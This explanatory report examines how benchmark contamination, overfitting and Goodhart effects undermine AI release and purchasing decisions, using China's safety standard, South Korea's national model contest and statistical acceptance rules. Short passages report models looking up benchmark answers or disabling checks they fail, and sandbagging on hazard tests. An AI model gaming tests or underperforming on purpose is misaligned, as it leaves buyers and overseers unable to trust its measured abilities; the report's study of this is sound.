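# Public benchmark scores as criteria for releasing and buying AI models: contamination, overfitting and gaming

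## What is a benchmark score, and why does it change when it becomes a target?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. MMLU, a much-cited benchmark, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the recipe behind most benchmarks: split the data into a training set and a test set, let developers do anything they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set.

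Benchmark results have long influenced AI funding. In 1987 the leading AI systems failed to beat much simpler statistical methods on a speech transcription benchmark run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That result helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, and a 2012 success on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled pictures, helped end it, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how benchmarks grew from an aid to funding decisions into machine learning's main method of evaluation. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), the state of the art is now largely whatever companies report in press releases and blog posts, on benchmarks they select themselves. Buyers read these figures too, and the US standards agency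 NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), describes automated benchmark tests as a common measuring instrument that can inform procurement but cannot meet every purpose of an evaluation.

When release and buying decisions depend on a benchmark score, developers have a reason to raise it by the easiest method, and some easy methods don't make the model any better at the work it will be used for.

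### How a score comes about

A test set is the group of questions or tasks that a tester uses to compute a score. Some have a single correct answer that a program can check. Others, such as "draft a reply to this complaint", need a rubric (a written list of what earns credit) and a grader to apply it. The grader is often another language model.

A model also needs a prompt, perhaps some tools such as a web browser, a limit on how long it may reason, and software to collect its answers. Together these make up the harness, which can change the score a good deal. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government AI institutes), notes that more reasoning effort generally improves results, and that two companies serving the same model may deliver materially different capabilities.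 The score also depends on the rule for combining attempts, and different legitimate rules measure different things. A model that solves each question on half of its tries scores 50% if the tester averages over tries, and 87.5% if the tester counts a question as solved when any of three independent tries succeeds.

### The questions and the work they stand for

The 500 questions in a test set matter mainly because they represent a target distribution, which is the whole range of tasks the buyer has in mind, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose 70% of an insurer's claims are simple and 30% are complicated, and a model handles 90% of the simple ones and 40% of the complicated ones correctly. It will get 75% of the insurer's work right, but it will score 65% on a benchmark split evenly between the two types. The figures differ because the mix of claims differs, even though no one has cheated.

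*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) makes a related distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Using results from 22 language models, NIST found that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy have to account for chance in which questions were included in the test.

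Even generalized accuracy can fall short of what a buyer wants. A model may do well on new questions like those in a multiple-choice science exam, but few laboratories need multiple-choice questions answered. Benchmark builders choose tasks partly for convenience. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual reasoning test tasks as text-only, easy to grade, and solvable by a human expert in several hours. Tests tend to leave out work that fails any of these conditions.

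The cleanest way to learn how a model performs on the target distribution is to test it on a fresh sample, meaning items that a tester draws at random from that distribution after the developer has finished the model. The score on a fresh sample estimates the model's true success rate, with a margin of error that depends mainly on the number of items. Once developers have had time to work with a published test set, a score on it no longer gives such an estimate. The difference matters most for an acceptance rule, the written condition a model must meet before someone releases or buys it. A developer can prepare for the exact questions if the rule is "at least 80% on benchmark X", but not if it is "at least 80% on 500 tasks drawn at random from last month's claims, after delivery".

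Preparation takes two main forms, contamination and adaptive overfitting. Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. It can be deliberate, but it can also happen because developers train on vast collections of web pages, some of which contain the questions. Adaptive overfitting requires no training on the questions. A developer scores a hundred variants of a model on the same test set, keeps the best, makes a hundred variants of that one and scores again. Each round favours variants whose mistakes happen to fall outside these particular questions. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how, in machine-learning competitions, a model's score on the public leaderboard keeps improving while its true performance does not. Testers can also overfit when they adjust prompts, so the International Network advises them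 to tune on one part of the questions and report results on another. It counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes.

One defence is a hidden test set, whose items the organiser keeps from developers. NIST now runs such a scheme. Developers volunteer models, and NIST runs them on "blind data" in a closed environment, according to its road map for the AI Technology Evaluation programme (2026). This secrecy makes contamination much harder, but it does less against adaptive overfitting if developers may submit repeatedly and see their score each time.

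### From 60% to 84% without learning anything

Contamination can raise a model's benchmark score well above its actual ability. Suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks in some field, and the benchmark for that field has 500 public questions. If the model has memorised the answers to 300 of them, it gets those right, plus 60% of the other 200, which is 120. Its score is 420 out of 500, or 84%. On 500 new questions, the same model would score about 60%.

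In general, if *a* is the ability and *f* the share of questions memorised, the score is

*S* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

and the gain from memorising is *f* × (1 − *a*), here 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 points. The gain is larger for weaker models, since a strong model would have answered most of the memorised questions correctly anyway. Contamination therefore does more than lift all scores together. An honest model with an ability of 80% scores 80% and loses to the 60% model with its 84%. Under an acceptance rule that demands 82%, the buyer rejects the better model and takes the worse one.

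A tester also cannot use the formula to work out a model's ability from its score alone. A score of 84% could equally come from a model with 84% ability and no memorised questions or from one that has memorised 420 answers and cannot answer any other questions. To tell them apart, the tester needs an estimate of *f* or a second test.

The arithmetic assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the rest. If the 300 included all 200 questions that the model would otherwise have missed, its score would be 100%.

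### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who joined the Bank of England in 1968. According to his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), the Bank asked him to find out whether the public's demand for money followed a predictable relationship with incomes and interest rates, and in the UK data he had, it did. The Bank used this finding as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years of his estimate, the equation for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, had broken down. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the new regime itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering far more attractive interest rates.

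Goodhart turned this into a footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. According to the footnote, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), a regularity that people have observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" when they start using it as a means of control. Goodhart later called the footnote "jocular" and found it slightly odd that his public reputation rested on it.

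The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 paper *'Improving ratings'* was about the audit of British universities. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, credit her with generalising Goodhart's point beyond monetary policy. Her sentence is also stronger than his because it omits his qualifier "will tend to".

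Donald Campbell, an American pioneer of programme evaluation, had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in work published in 1976. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will attract corruption and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor. An encyclopaedia entry on *Campbell's Law* gives his example of police forces judged by the share of crimes they solve. Officers fail to record complaints, or delay recording them until they have solved the case, and they press suspects to confess, in return for lighter treatment, to crimes they did not commit. The result is a misleading number and worse policing. Similarly, in AI, a contaminated score misleads the buyer, and a developer who spends months on multiple-choice technique is not using that time for anything a customer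 needs.

### Four ways for the measure and the goal to part

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the mechanisms behind the law into four, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest variant. A score is ability plus some luck, so picking the highest score tends to select for good luck as well as high ability. Suppose the abilities of competing models vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the luck of which 500 questions are in the test adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If both follow a bell curve, ability accounts for 9/(9 + 4.8), or about 65%, of the variance in scores. A model that scores 66%, six points above average, then has an expected ability of about 64%. The shortfall grows if a developer tries many versions and publishes only the best, a practice known as selective submission. Manheim and Garrabrant regard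 this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It can be corrected for, as in the calculation above, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) accordingly treats it as the easiest variant to overcome. One critic, in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, doubts that it belongs under Goodhart's name at all. The objection has some merit, because the score still tracks ability and the higher-scoring model is still likely to be the better one.

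*Extremal* Goodhart appears when scores move into a range where the old relationship between score and ability no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. In a benchmark, the problem appears near the top of the scale. Suppose 20 of the 500 answers in the official key are wrong. This hardly matters among models scoring between 40% and 70%. But a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%, and one that scores 99% must have reproduced at least 15 of the errors, so above 96% a higher score is a bad sign. Scores on popular benchmarks reach this range quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate, meaning that they stop separating the best models, within two years of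 release.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that does not advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skill, after which the results of two tests agree less well. An AI developer does the same by drilling a model on the multiple-choice format. The model learns to eliminate implausible options, so its score on a chemistry test rises even though it knows no more chemistry. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers are often long, so a grader may come to reward length, and selecting for high grades then produces longer answers that are no better.

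*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. In the usual example, which may be apocryphal, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. A vendor does something similar if it knows that a contract depends on scoring 80% on a public benchmark and trains on the benchmark's questions to get there. The 84% model above belongs here if its developer trained on the questions deliberately, and under causal Goodhart if the developer collected them by accident with the rest of the web. The score is equally wrong either way, but the remedy may differ, because an honest developer will help look for leaked questions that a dishonest one would hide.

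The party gaming the benchmark can now also be the model itself. The 2022 scaling paper left out adversarial effects on the grounds that its models were too weak to use such strategies. Four years later, the International Network's list of common testing problems includes models looking up benchmark answers online or disabling checks that they fail.

### What the law leaves open

None of this shows that a rising score is false, and Goodhart's own example is a reason not to read his law that way. According to his memoir, the equation for broad money broke down while the equation for narrow money (M1) stayed stable through the same disturbed years. In most developed countries, the older equations became somewhat less reliable, but the one that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's chosen indicator.

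El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed, especially on how common very large gaps are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. When very large gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from the gap and are poor evidence about the goal. Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so the theorem is only a guide here, but it suggests checking whether a few models have enormous advantages unrelated to ability, as the one with 300 memorised answers does.

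Although thousands of researchers competed for years on the same public image-recognition test sets, Hardt reports that the ranking of models on ImageNet carried over well to many other datasets. These included ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. The accuracy figures did not carry over. This is a problem for acceptance rules, which usually name a figure, because evidence that benchmarks pick the better of two models does not show that a model with 80% on the test will get 80% of the work right. Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what a model saw in training, so a worse model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test".

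So each case needs its own evidence, and the most direct evidence is a score on a second test that nobody has been trying to raise. Suppose another developer spends a year on real improvements, and its model goes from solving 60% of the tasks in the field to solving 84%. It ties with the model that memorised 300 answers on the 500 public questions. On 500 new questions, the improved model gets about 420 right, while the model that memorised answers gets about 300.

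## Which release and purchasing decisions rest on benchmark scores?

Written rules make some official decisions about AI models depend on a test score, while in others the score is one of several factors. A Chinese standard sets pass marks for public AI services. South Korea's contest for state-supported models converts benchmark scores into points and adds them to marks from experts and users. EU law and US procurement policy have called for testing without setting a required score. Developers launching a model mostly choose which scores to show. The benefit to a developer of preparing for a test depends on who writes and runs it, whether the developer can see the questions in advance, and the consequences of failing.

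### China: pass marks on a question bank

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The standard mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include most public chatbots. The T in its number means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports the filing and registration of AI services, so providers have a strong reason to comply. CSET thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

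The main requirement is that at least 90% of a model's sampled output be free of 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and, in fields such as medicine, serious factual errors. The test therefore measures compliance with Chinese content rules as well as safety in the usual sense.

An annex headed "for reference" describes how to test a model. It calls for three item banks (large pools of questions from which each test is drawn), each updated at least once a month.

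| Item bank | Minimum size | Minimum number drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may produce risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automatic checks | At least 90% acceptable answers in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The largest question bank must include at least 50 questions on each of 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so whoever builds a bank of 2,000 can choose the topics of the remaining 870.

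The limit on refusing harmless questions stops a model from passing by refusing everything. Such a model would produce almost no risky content and would score 100% on the questions it should refuse, but it would also refuse questions about Chinese history, geography or health, which are among the subjects the third bank has to cover. The 95% and 5% figures appear only in the annex. The main text includes the 90% rule, but for refusals it requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, without giving a percentage.

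Providers may write the questions themselves. The standard requires them to repeat in-house safety assessments after important updates, and it lists a question bank among the measures they can take during training. They may use this bank "to optimize the model" and then test the model again. An assessor who follows the annex checks the training records for evidence of such measures. The instructions for building the test bank do not require its questions to differ from those the provider used for training.

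Training a model on dangerous questions is a sensible way to make it safer, and a regulator should want providers to do it. But a high score on the same question bank is then poor evidence of how the model will answer other questions. Monthly updates help to the extent that new questions replace old ones, and the annex does not specify how many should be replaced.

The annex is stricter about training data. To check whether a provider has filtered its data properly, the tester draws at least 4,000 items at random from the data itself, and 96% of them must be acceptable. The 1,000 test questions, by contrast, are a random sample of the bank, which contains only questions that somebody chose to write, so the 90% figure may not reflect what users ask.

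The standard also serves as a reference for government departments and outside evaluators. It does not specify whether officials must use the provider's question bank or write their own and keep it hidden, so the text leaves unclear how far a provider can prepare for an official test. Under the annex, a model's output is "non-compliant" if it misses any one of the figures in the table. The standard does not set the consequences of failing, which depend on the filing and registration process.

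### South Korea: points for a benchmark score

In June 2025 South Korea launched a contest to develop a national foundation model, a general-purpose model on which companies and public bodies can build services. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The government chose five teams and planned to narrow them down to two in stages.

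Each team receives a mark out of 100, with up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 from a panel of experts and 25 from users. In the first round, in January 2026, LG AI Research led all three parts and scored 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. It earned 33.6 points for benchmarks, 31.6 from the experts and the full 25 from users. Of the 40 points available for benchmarks, 20 were for 13 widely recognised tests and 10 were for benchmarks from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body.

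The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, the best-known company to leave in that round, because of how its model was built rather than its score. The model relied on ready-made video and audio components, but the rules required teams to train their models from scratch, a requirement that was binding in a way no benchmark score was. NC AI was also eliminated, and the ministry recruited a small company, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place.

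In the second round, the ministry gave 25 of the 40 benchmark points to one outside score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A private company in San Francisco compiles it from nine tests, including simulated office work, coding, hard science questions and using software tools in banking. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (Seo, 2026) reports that the ministry commissioned the company to evaluate the Korean models, so the teams could not simply report their own results. The other 15 points came from NIA's tests of ability, safety and reliability in a Korean setting.

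Motif scored 47 on the index, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG AI Research, the winner of the first round, with 31. On 18 August 2026, five days after these figures came out, the ministry eliminated Motif "by a narrow margin", as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). The three remaining teams are each to receive about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* puts the rental cost at about 40 billion won per team, or roughly $30 million.

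### Why the team with the best index score lost

The ministry at first published only averages and gaps. It released the full scores on the evening of 27 August, after Motif filed an objection that day. SK Telecom scored 70.6 points, Upstage 69.9, LG AI Research 69.0 and Motif 65.8, according to *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, a column by Lee Seung-hyun (2026), an adjunct professor at Gachon University.

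| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Motif | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 24.6 (first) | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 (last) | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 (last) | 17.6 | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 (last) | 68.8 | 4.8 |

News reports disagree about whether the user evaluation decided Motif's result. Money Today calls it the deciding factor. Asia Business Daily reports that the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said it did not determine the outcome, though he also blamed Motif's relatively low usability score. The published figures support Money Today. Without the user points, Motif has 51.7 points and the other three teams average about 51.2, so at least one of them was behind Motif until the user points were added.

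Those points came from 49 professional users and a panel of 185 members of the public. It is hard to know how much they were judging the models themselves. In the first round, users tried websites that the teams had built around their models, and a good website can make up for a weaker model. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean data company, raises this problem in Seo's *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (2026) and suggests recording which model version and surrounding system the users tested. Motif also asked whether the users knew whose model they were trying, since a familiar brand could have influenced them.

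Motif mainly objected to how the contest converted index scores into points. Its 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about four points in the contest, according to The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The published figures are consistent with dividing the index score by four, since the index runs to 100 and was worth 25 points. That would give Motif just under 12 points for its score of 47 and LG just under 8 for its 31.

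Another reasonable formula would have given the best team all 25 points and the others a share in proportion to their index scores. Motif would then have gained about 13 points and LG about 9. If everything else had stayed the same, Motif would have finished on about 78.9 and LG on about 77.7, and LG would have been eliminated. The conversion formula determined how much a lead on the benchmark counted, and the choice of formula was enough to change which team stayed in.

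Lee Seung-hyun defends the smaller gap as a proper correction, because nobody knows exactly what a difference of 16 index points means in practice. That is a fair reason for caution about the index, but the ministry seems to have simply divided by four, which shrinks every gap by the same factor. This limits the index's influence without correcting for any uncertainty in it.

The ministry defended the result by saying that the contest was meant to produce models people would use. It had therefore raised the weight of usability in the expert evaluation from 10 points to 15, and it had agreed the criteria with the teams and announced them publicly. This is a strong answer to the charge that the ministry ignored the best model, because the team that leads on nine mostly technical tests may not have the most useful product, and all four teams knew the weights. It does less to meet Motif's request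 for the reasoning behind the expert marks. Ten experts controlled 35 points, and even Lee Seung-hyun, who sides with the ministry on most issues, considers that panel small and its judgements hard to reproduce.

Motif had not asked to return to the contest. On 10 September the agency running the evaluation told Motif that it had dismissed the company's objection. According to Kim (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*, the notice gave no specific reasons, and the ministry promised to explain them to Motif separately.

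### Had Motif prepared for the index?

Competitors had a different explanation for Motif's 47. AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "only data partner" for Motif's model. The announcement led to an accusation of "benchmaxing", which means designing data and training to score highly on a particular benchmark (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026, *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*). Motif replied that the partnership was meant to improve the model's performance as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools), not just its benchmark scores.

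According to industry sources cited in Seo (2026), *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, AfterQuery had also approached other teams around the time of a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, offering data and methods that could raise particular scores. The ministry answered that Artificial Analysis had looked for systematic memorisation or overfitting and found no evidence of either. Critics pointed out that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers. Without seeing the training data, it cannot rule out that Motif trained on material close to the tests.

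Lee Seung-hyun's column adds that Motif bought a dataset related to the index. Motif denies any separate training to raise its score, and nobody has established that it cheated. One competitor proposed that Motif publish its scores before and after its work with AfterQuery. This would show how much the score rose, but not how much of the rise came from test preparation. Practice on agent tasks can also raise the score by making the model better at such tasks, which customers would want. Separating the two effects would require measuring how much the same training improved results on new, similar tasks.

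The NIA benchmarks are a poor check of this kind, even though Motif came last on them. The index tests only English text, while NIA tests Korean language and culture as well as safety, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other without any gaming. The differences were also small. Motif got 12.7 of 15 points, and the average for all four teams was about 13.1, assuming the other teams' index scores were also divided by four. A gap of 0.4 points is weak evidence that a high index score didn't reflect real ability.

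The column's stronger argument is about incentives and does not depend on whether Motif did anything wrong. Lee Seung-hyun argues that if the index alone had decided the contest, every team would have concentrated on it in the next round and spent public money climbing a private company's leaderboard. He thinks a weight of 20 to 30% is reasonable for an outside index. Artificial Analysis has said it will regularly change its tests, weights and scoring to keep developers from targeting them. The Korean contest used this changing index in a fixed points table that it announced beforehand.

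If the accounts of AfterQuery's approach are right, a quarter of the marks was evidently enough to create a market for help with the index. The lower weight limited the damage a misleading index score could have done, since Motif led on the index and still lost, but it would also have limited the reward for a lead earned honestly. Moving points to other parts of the contest helps only if those parts are harder to influence and at least as informative. When others called for a smaller benchmark share, one participating company objected that the points would go to experts and users, and that the expert marking was already unclear.

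### The target moves

The index has also become a measure of whether the whole Korean programme is succeeding. In August the leading American models scored between 61 and 63. By the government's reckoning, a model needed more than 57 points to reach 95% of frontier performance, so Motif was about ten points short and LG more than 26. This treats 95% of an index score as 95% of a model's ability, which is a large assumption for a weighted mix of nine tests. Because the target depends on the world's best models, a team can improve for months and still end up further from it.

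Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, has questioned whether the evaluation system still suits a field whose trends change every three to six months. For the third round, his ministry plans a "moving target", with criteria it will work out with the remaining teams, according to Seo's *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (2026). Changing the tests makes them harder to prepare for but also makes the rules easier to dispute. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University wants the ministry to give teams specific targets and milestones in advance, so that they can prepare and will accept the result. Lee Seung-hyun likewise warns that flexibility explained only afterwards can look like an abuse of discretion.

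A ministry can partly meet both demands by announcing the kinds of task, the weights and the conversion formula well ahead of time while keeping the questions secret. It should not let the finalists shape the criteria around their own strengths. At least two of the three remaining teams have called for changes to the weights or for benchmarks to count for less, and all three had scored below Motif on the index.

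The third evaluation was under way in October 2026, and the ministry expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that the ministry also plans a separate 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) programme for more advanced models, to start in March 2027. It is not yet settled how the two programmes will fit together. Some experts doubt that anyone will want the contest's winning models if the new programme produces better ones.

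### Laws and purchasing rules without a pass mark

The EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a legal role. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, benchmarks are supposed to inform the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems under Article 15. They also help determine which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" under Article 51 and Annex XIII, a category that brings additional duties for the developer. A benchmark result can therefore count as evidence for putting a model in the stricter category, but the Act does not name a particular test or set a threshold score.

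Lee Seung-hyun thinks regulators deliberately avoid naming benchmarks because they know that a named benchmark becomes a target. That may be part of the reason, but there may also be no benchmark good enough to name. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, reviewed about 110 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks and describe the available methods as far from standardised. One problem they cite is the reuse of old material. An earlier study found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other domains. An official who relied on such a benchmark would need to check whether it measured the risk that the law addresses.

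Leaving the choice of test open also has drawbacks, because the developer and the regulator can each choose results that suit them, and the developer cannot know in advance which score will matter. The Chinese standard is a compromise that fixes the pass marks, the topics and the minimum number of questions, but lets whoever builds the question bank choose the questions.

The Biden administration faced the same difficulty when it tried to put conditions on the AI that federal agencies buy. It issued an executive order in October 2023, and two days later the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out such policies, released draft guidance. In *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, Burtell and Toner (2024) argued that agencies lacked the means to apply such conditions. They contrasted AI with drinking water, for which the US Environmental Protection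 Agency keeps a list of contaminants, with a method for detecting each one and a concentration it considers acceptable. For AI, agencies had goals such as "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and links to dozens of testing methods, but no agreement on which to use or what result was good enough.

Burtell and Toner wanted different tests for different kinds of system, such as software that processes applications for housing assistance and software that recognises animals in photographs. But they thought it wrong to let each agency, or individual members of its staff, decide what level of performance was acceptable. Their example of the harm a bad system can do is MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, some of whom lost their homes. The state needed to know how often the system would accuse innocent people in the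 cases it would handle, and could have learned little about that from a general benchmark score.

That was the position in March 2024, and the Trump administration has since revoked the executive order. The case shows how a government can make testing a condition of purchase before it has a test to specify. A score on a familiar public benchmark is then a tempting substitute, because it is available and lets buyers compare vendors quickly.

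### Scores at launch, and tests a developer may want to fail

Developers also rely on familiar benchmarks when they launch models, and may spend heavily to score well on them. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to obtain a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, became a standard part of such launches. A high score on it helps to sell a model, but customers can still weigh it against price, speed or a trial on their own work, whereas a minimum score in a contract excludes every model below it.

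The incentive reverses when a release rule requires a low score on a hazard test, such as one that measures whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A developer then benefits if its model scores lower than it could. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can deliberately make models underperform, a practice known as sandbagging. The EU's systemic-risk category can create the same incentive, since strong results may bring extra duties. A developer could want a high score for its launch announcement and a low one for the regulator, even when both tests measure much the same ability.

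Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that scores on many safety benchmarks where higher is better correlate closely with a model's general capabilities. A developer can then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The study's term for this is "safetywashing". A buyer who requires a minimum score on such a benchmark may get a more capable model without getting a safer one.

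## What does passing a fixed test set guarantee, compared with passing a fresh random sample?

A contract or release rule can demand 90% accuracy in two ways that sound much alike:

- The model answers at least 90% of these 1,000 questions correctly.
- The model is at least 90% correct on the target distribution, judged from 1,000 questions that the tester draws after the developer has finished the model.

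The fixed-list rule covers only 1,000 particular questions, so running them almost settles whether a model passes. The fresh-sample rule covers all the work those questions represent. Nobody will test most of that work, so the tester has to infer the result from the sample and accept a margin of error. Despite this uncertainty, only the fresh sample supports a conclusion about questions outside the test.

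### What 900 correct answers out of 1,000 support

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 fresh questions right. Let *p* be its true success rate over the whole target distribution and *p̂* the share it gets right in a sample of *n* questions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the sample overstates the true rate by ε or more:

P(*p̂* − *p* ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²*n*)

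Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln 20 / (2*n*)), which is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 questions. So if a model answers 900 of them correctly, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 86.1%.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any scoring scale with a top and a bottom, and that generality makes it loose. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the number of right answers follows the binomial distribution and the tester can do better. The exact lower bound is the value of *p* at which a model would have a 5% chance of getting 900 or more:

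Σ C(1000, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻*ⁱ* = 0.05, summing from *i* = 900 to 1,000

The solution is about 0.883, so the true rate is above about 88%, with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that a model with a true rate of 88.3% or less would reach 900 at most one time in twenty.

For rare and serious errors, a buyer may prefer to count failures. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. With *q* at 1% and 299 trials, this is just under 5%, so 299 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If one trial fails, the buyer needs 473 trials to support the same claim. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, more than most buyers could afford to grade by hand.

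The contract also has to settle whether the buyer or the seller bears the risk of a wrong result due to chance. With a pass mark of 900 out of 1,000, a model whose true rate is exactly 90% passes about 53% of the time, and one at 88% passes about 3% of the time. A buyer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90% needs a pass mark of 916, but a model with a true rate of 92% would then fail about three times in ten. Using more questions reduces the risk for both sides. With 10,000 questions, the pass mark for the same confidence is 9,050, or 90.5%.

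A result on a fixed test set is also uncertain, though less so than one on a fresh random sample, because language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Testers usually calculate the margin of error from the spread of scores across questions. NIST points out that this margin is too wide for a claim about the benchmark's own questions. It is valid for a claim about the wider population of similar questions, and testers can narrow it by running each question several times.

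### What the calculation takes for granted

The draws have to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 test items come from 100 customers who each sent ten nearly identical requests. The tester then has closer to 100 independent draws than 1,000, and 90 right out of 100 only supports the claim that the true rate is at least about 84%.

The developer also has to finish the model, and the prompts, tools and settings in the harness, before the sample is drawn. If the developer runs the model as an online service, it can change the model after the test, so the model in use may no longer be the one that passed.

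Finally, the tester has to know the target distribution and be able to draw from it. A random draw from a question bank, as in China's standard, supports a conclusion only about that bank, and a developer who knows the bank can store all its answers and pass every draw. A random draw from last month's insurance claims is much better, though a flood next month may change the mix of claims. Landgrebe and Smith state the general assumption that training, test and deployment data all come from one fixed distribution.

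### A table of stored answers

The simplest way to satisfy the fixed-list rule is to store a table of the 1,000 answers. If each question has four options, an answer takes two bits and the whole table takes 250 bytes. The table scores 100% on the list, but on any other four-option question it can only guess, and it will be right a quarter of the time. It doesn't need all the answers to satisfy the rule. With 867 stored and guesses for the rest, its expected score is just over 900.

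No vendor would sell such a table, but it shows that a system can pass the fixed-list rule with any level of ability on other questions, including none. A language model that has memorised part of a test set, like the one that scored 84% in the earlier example, answers the memorised questions as the table would and has to solve the rest.

Hoeffding's inequality does not rule out the table, because the 5% is a probability over the random draw of questions. The inequality bounds how often a draw would overstate the ability of a model that already exists. With a published list, somebody builds the model after the questions are chosen, so no random draw remains to which the 5% could apply.

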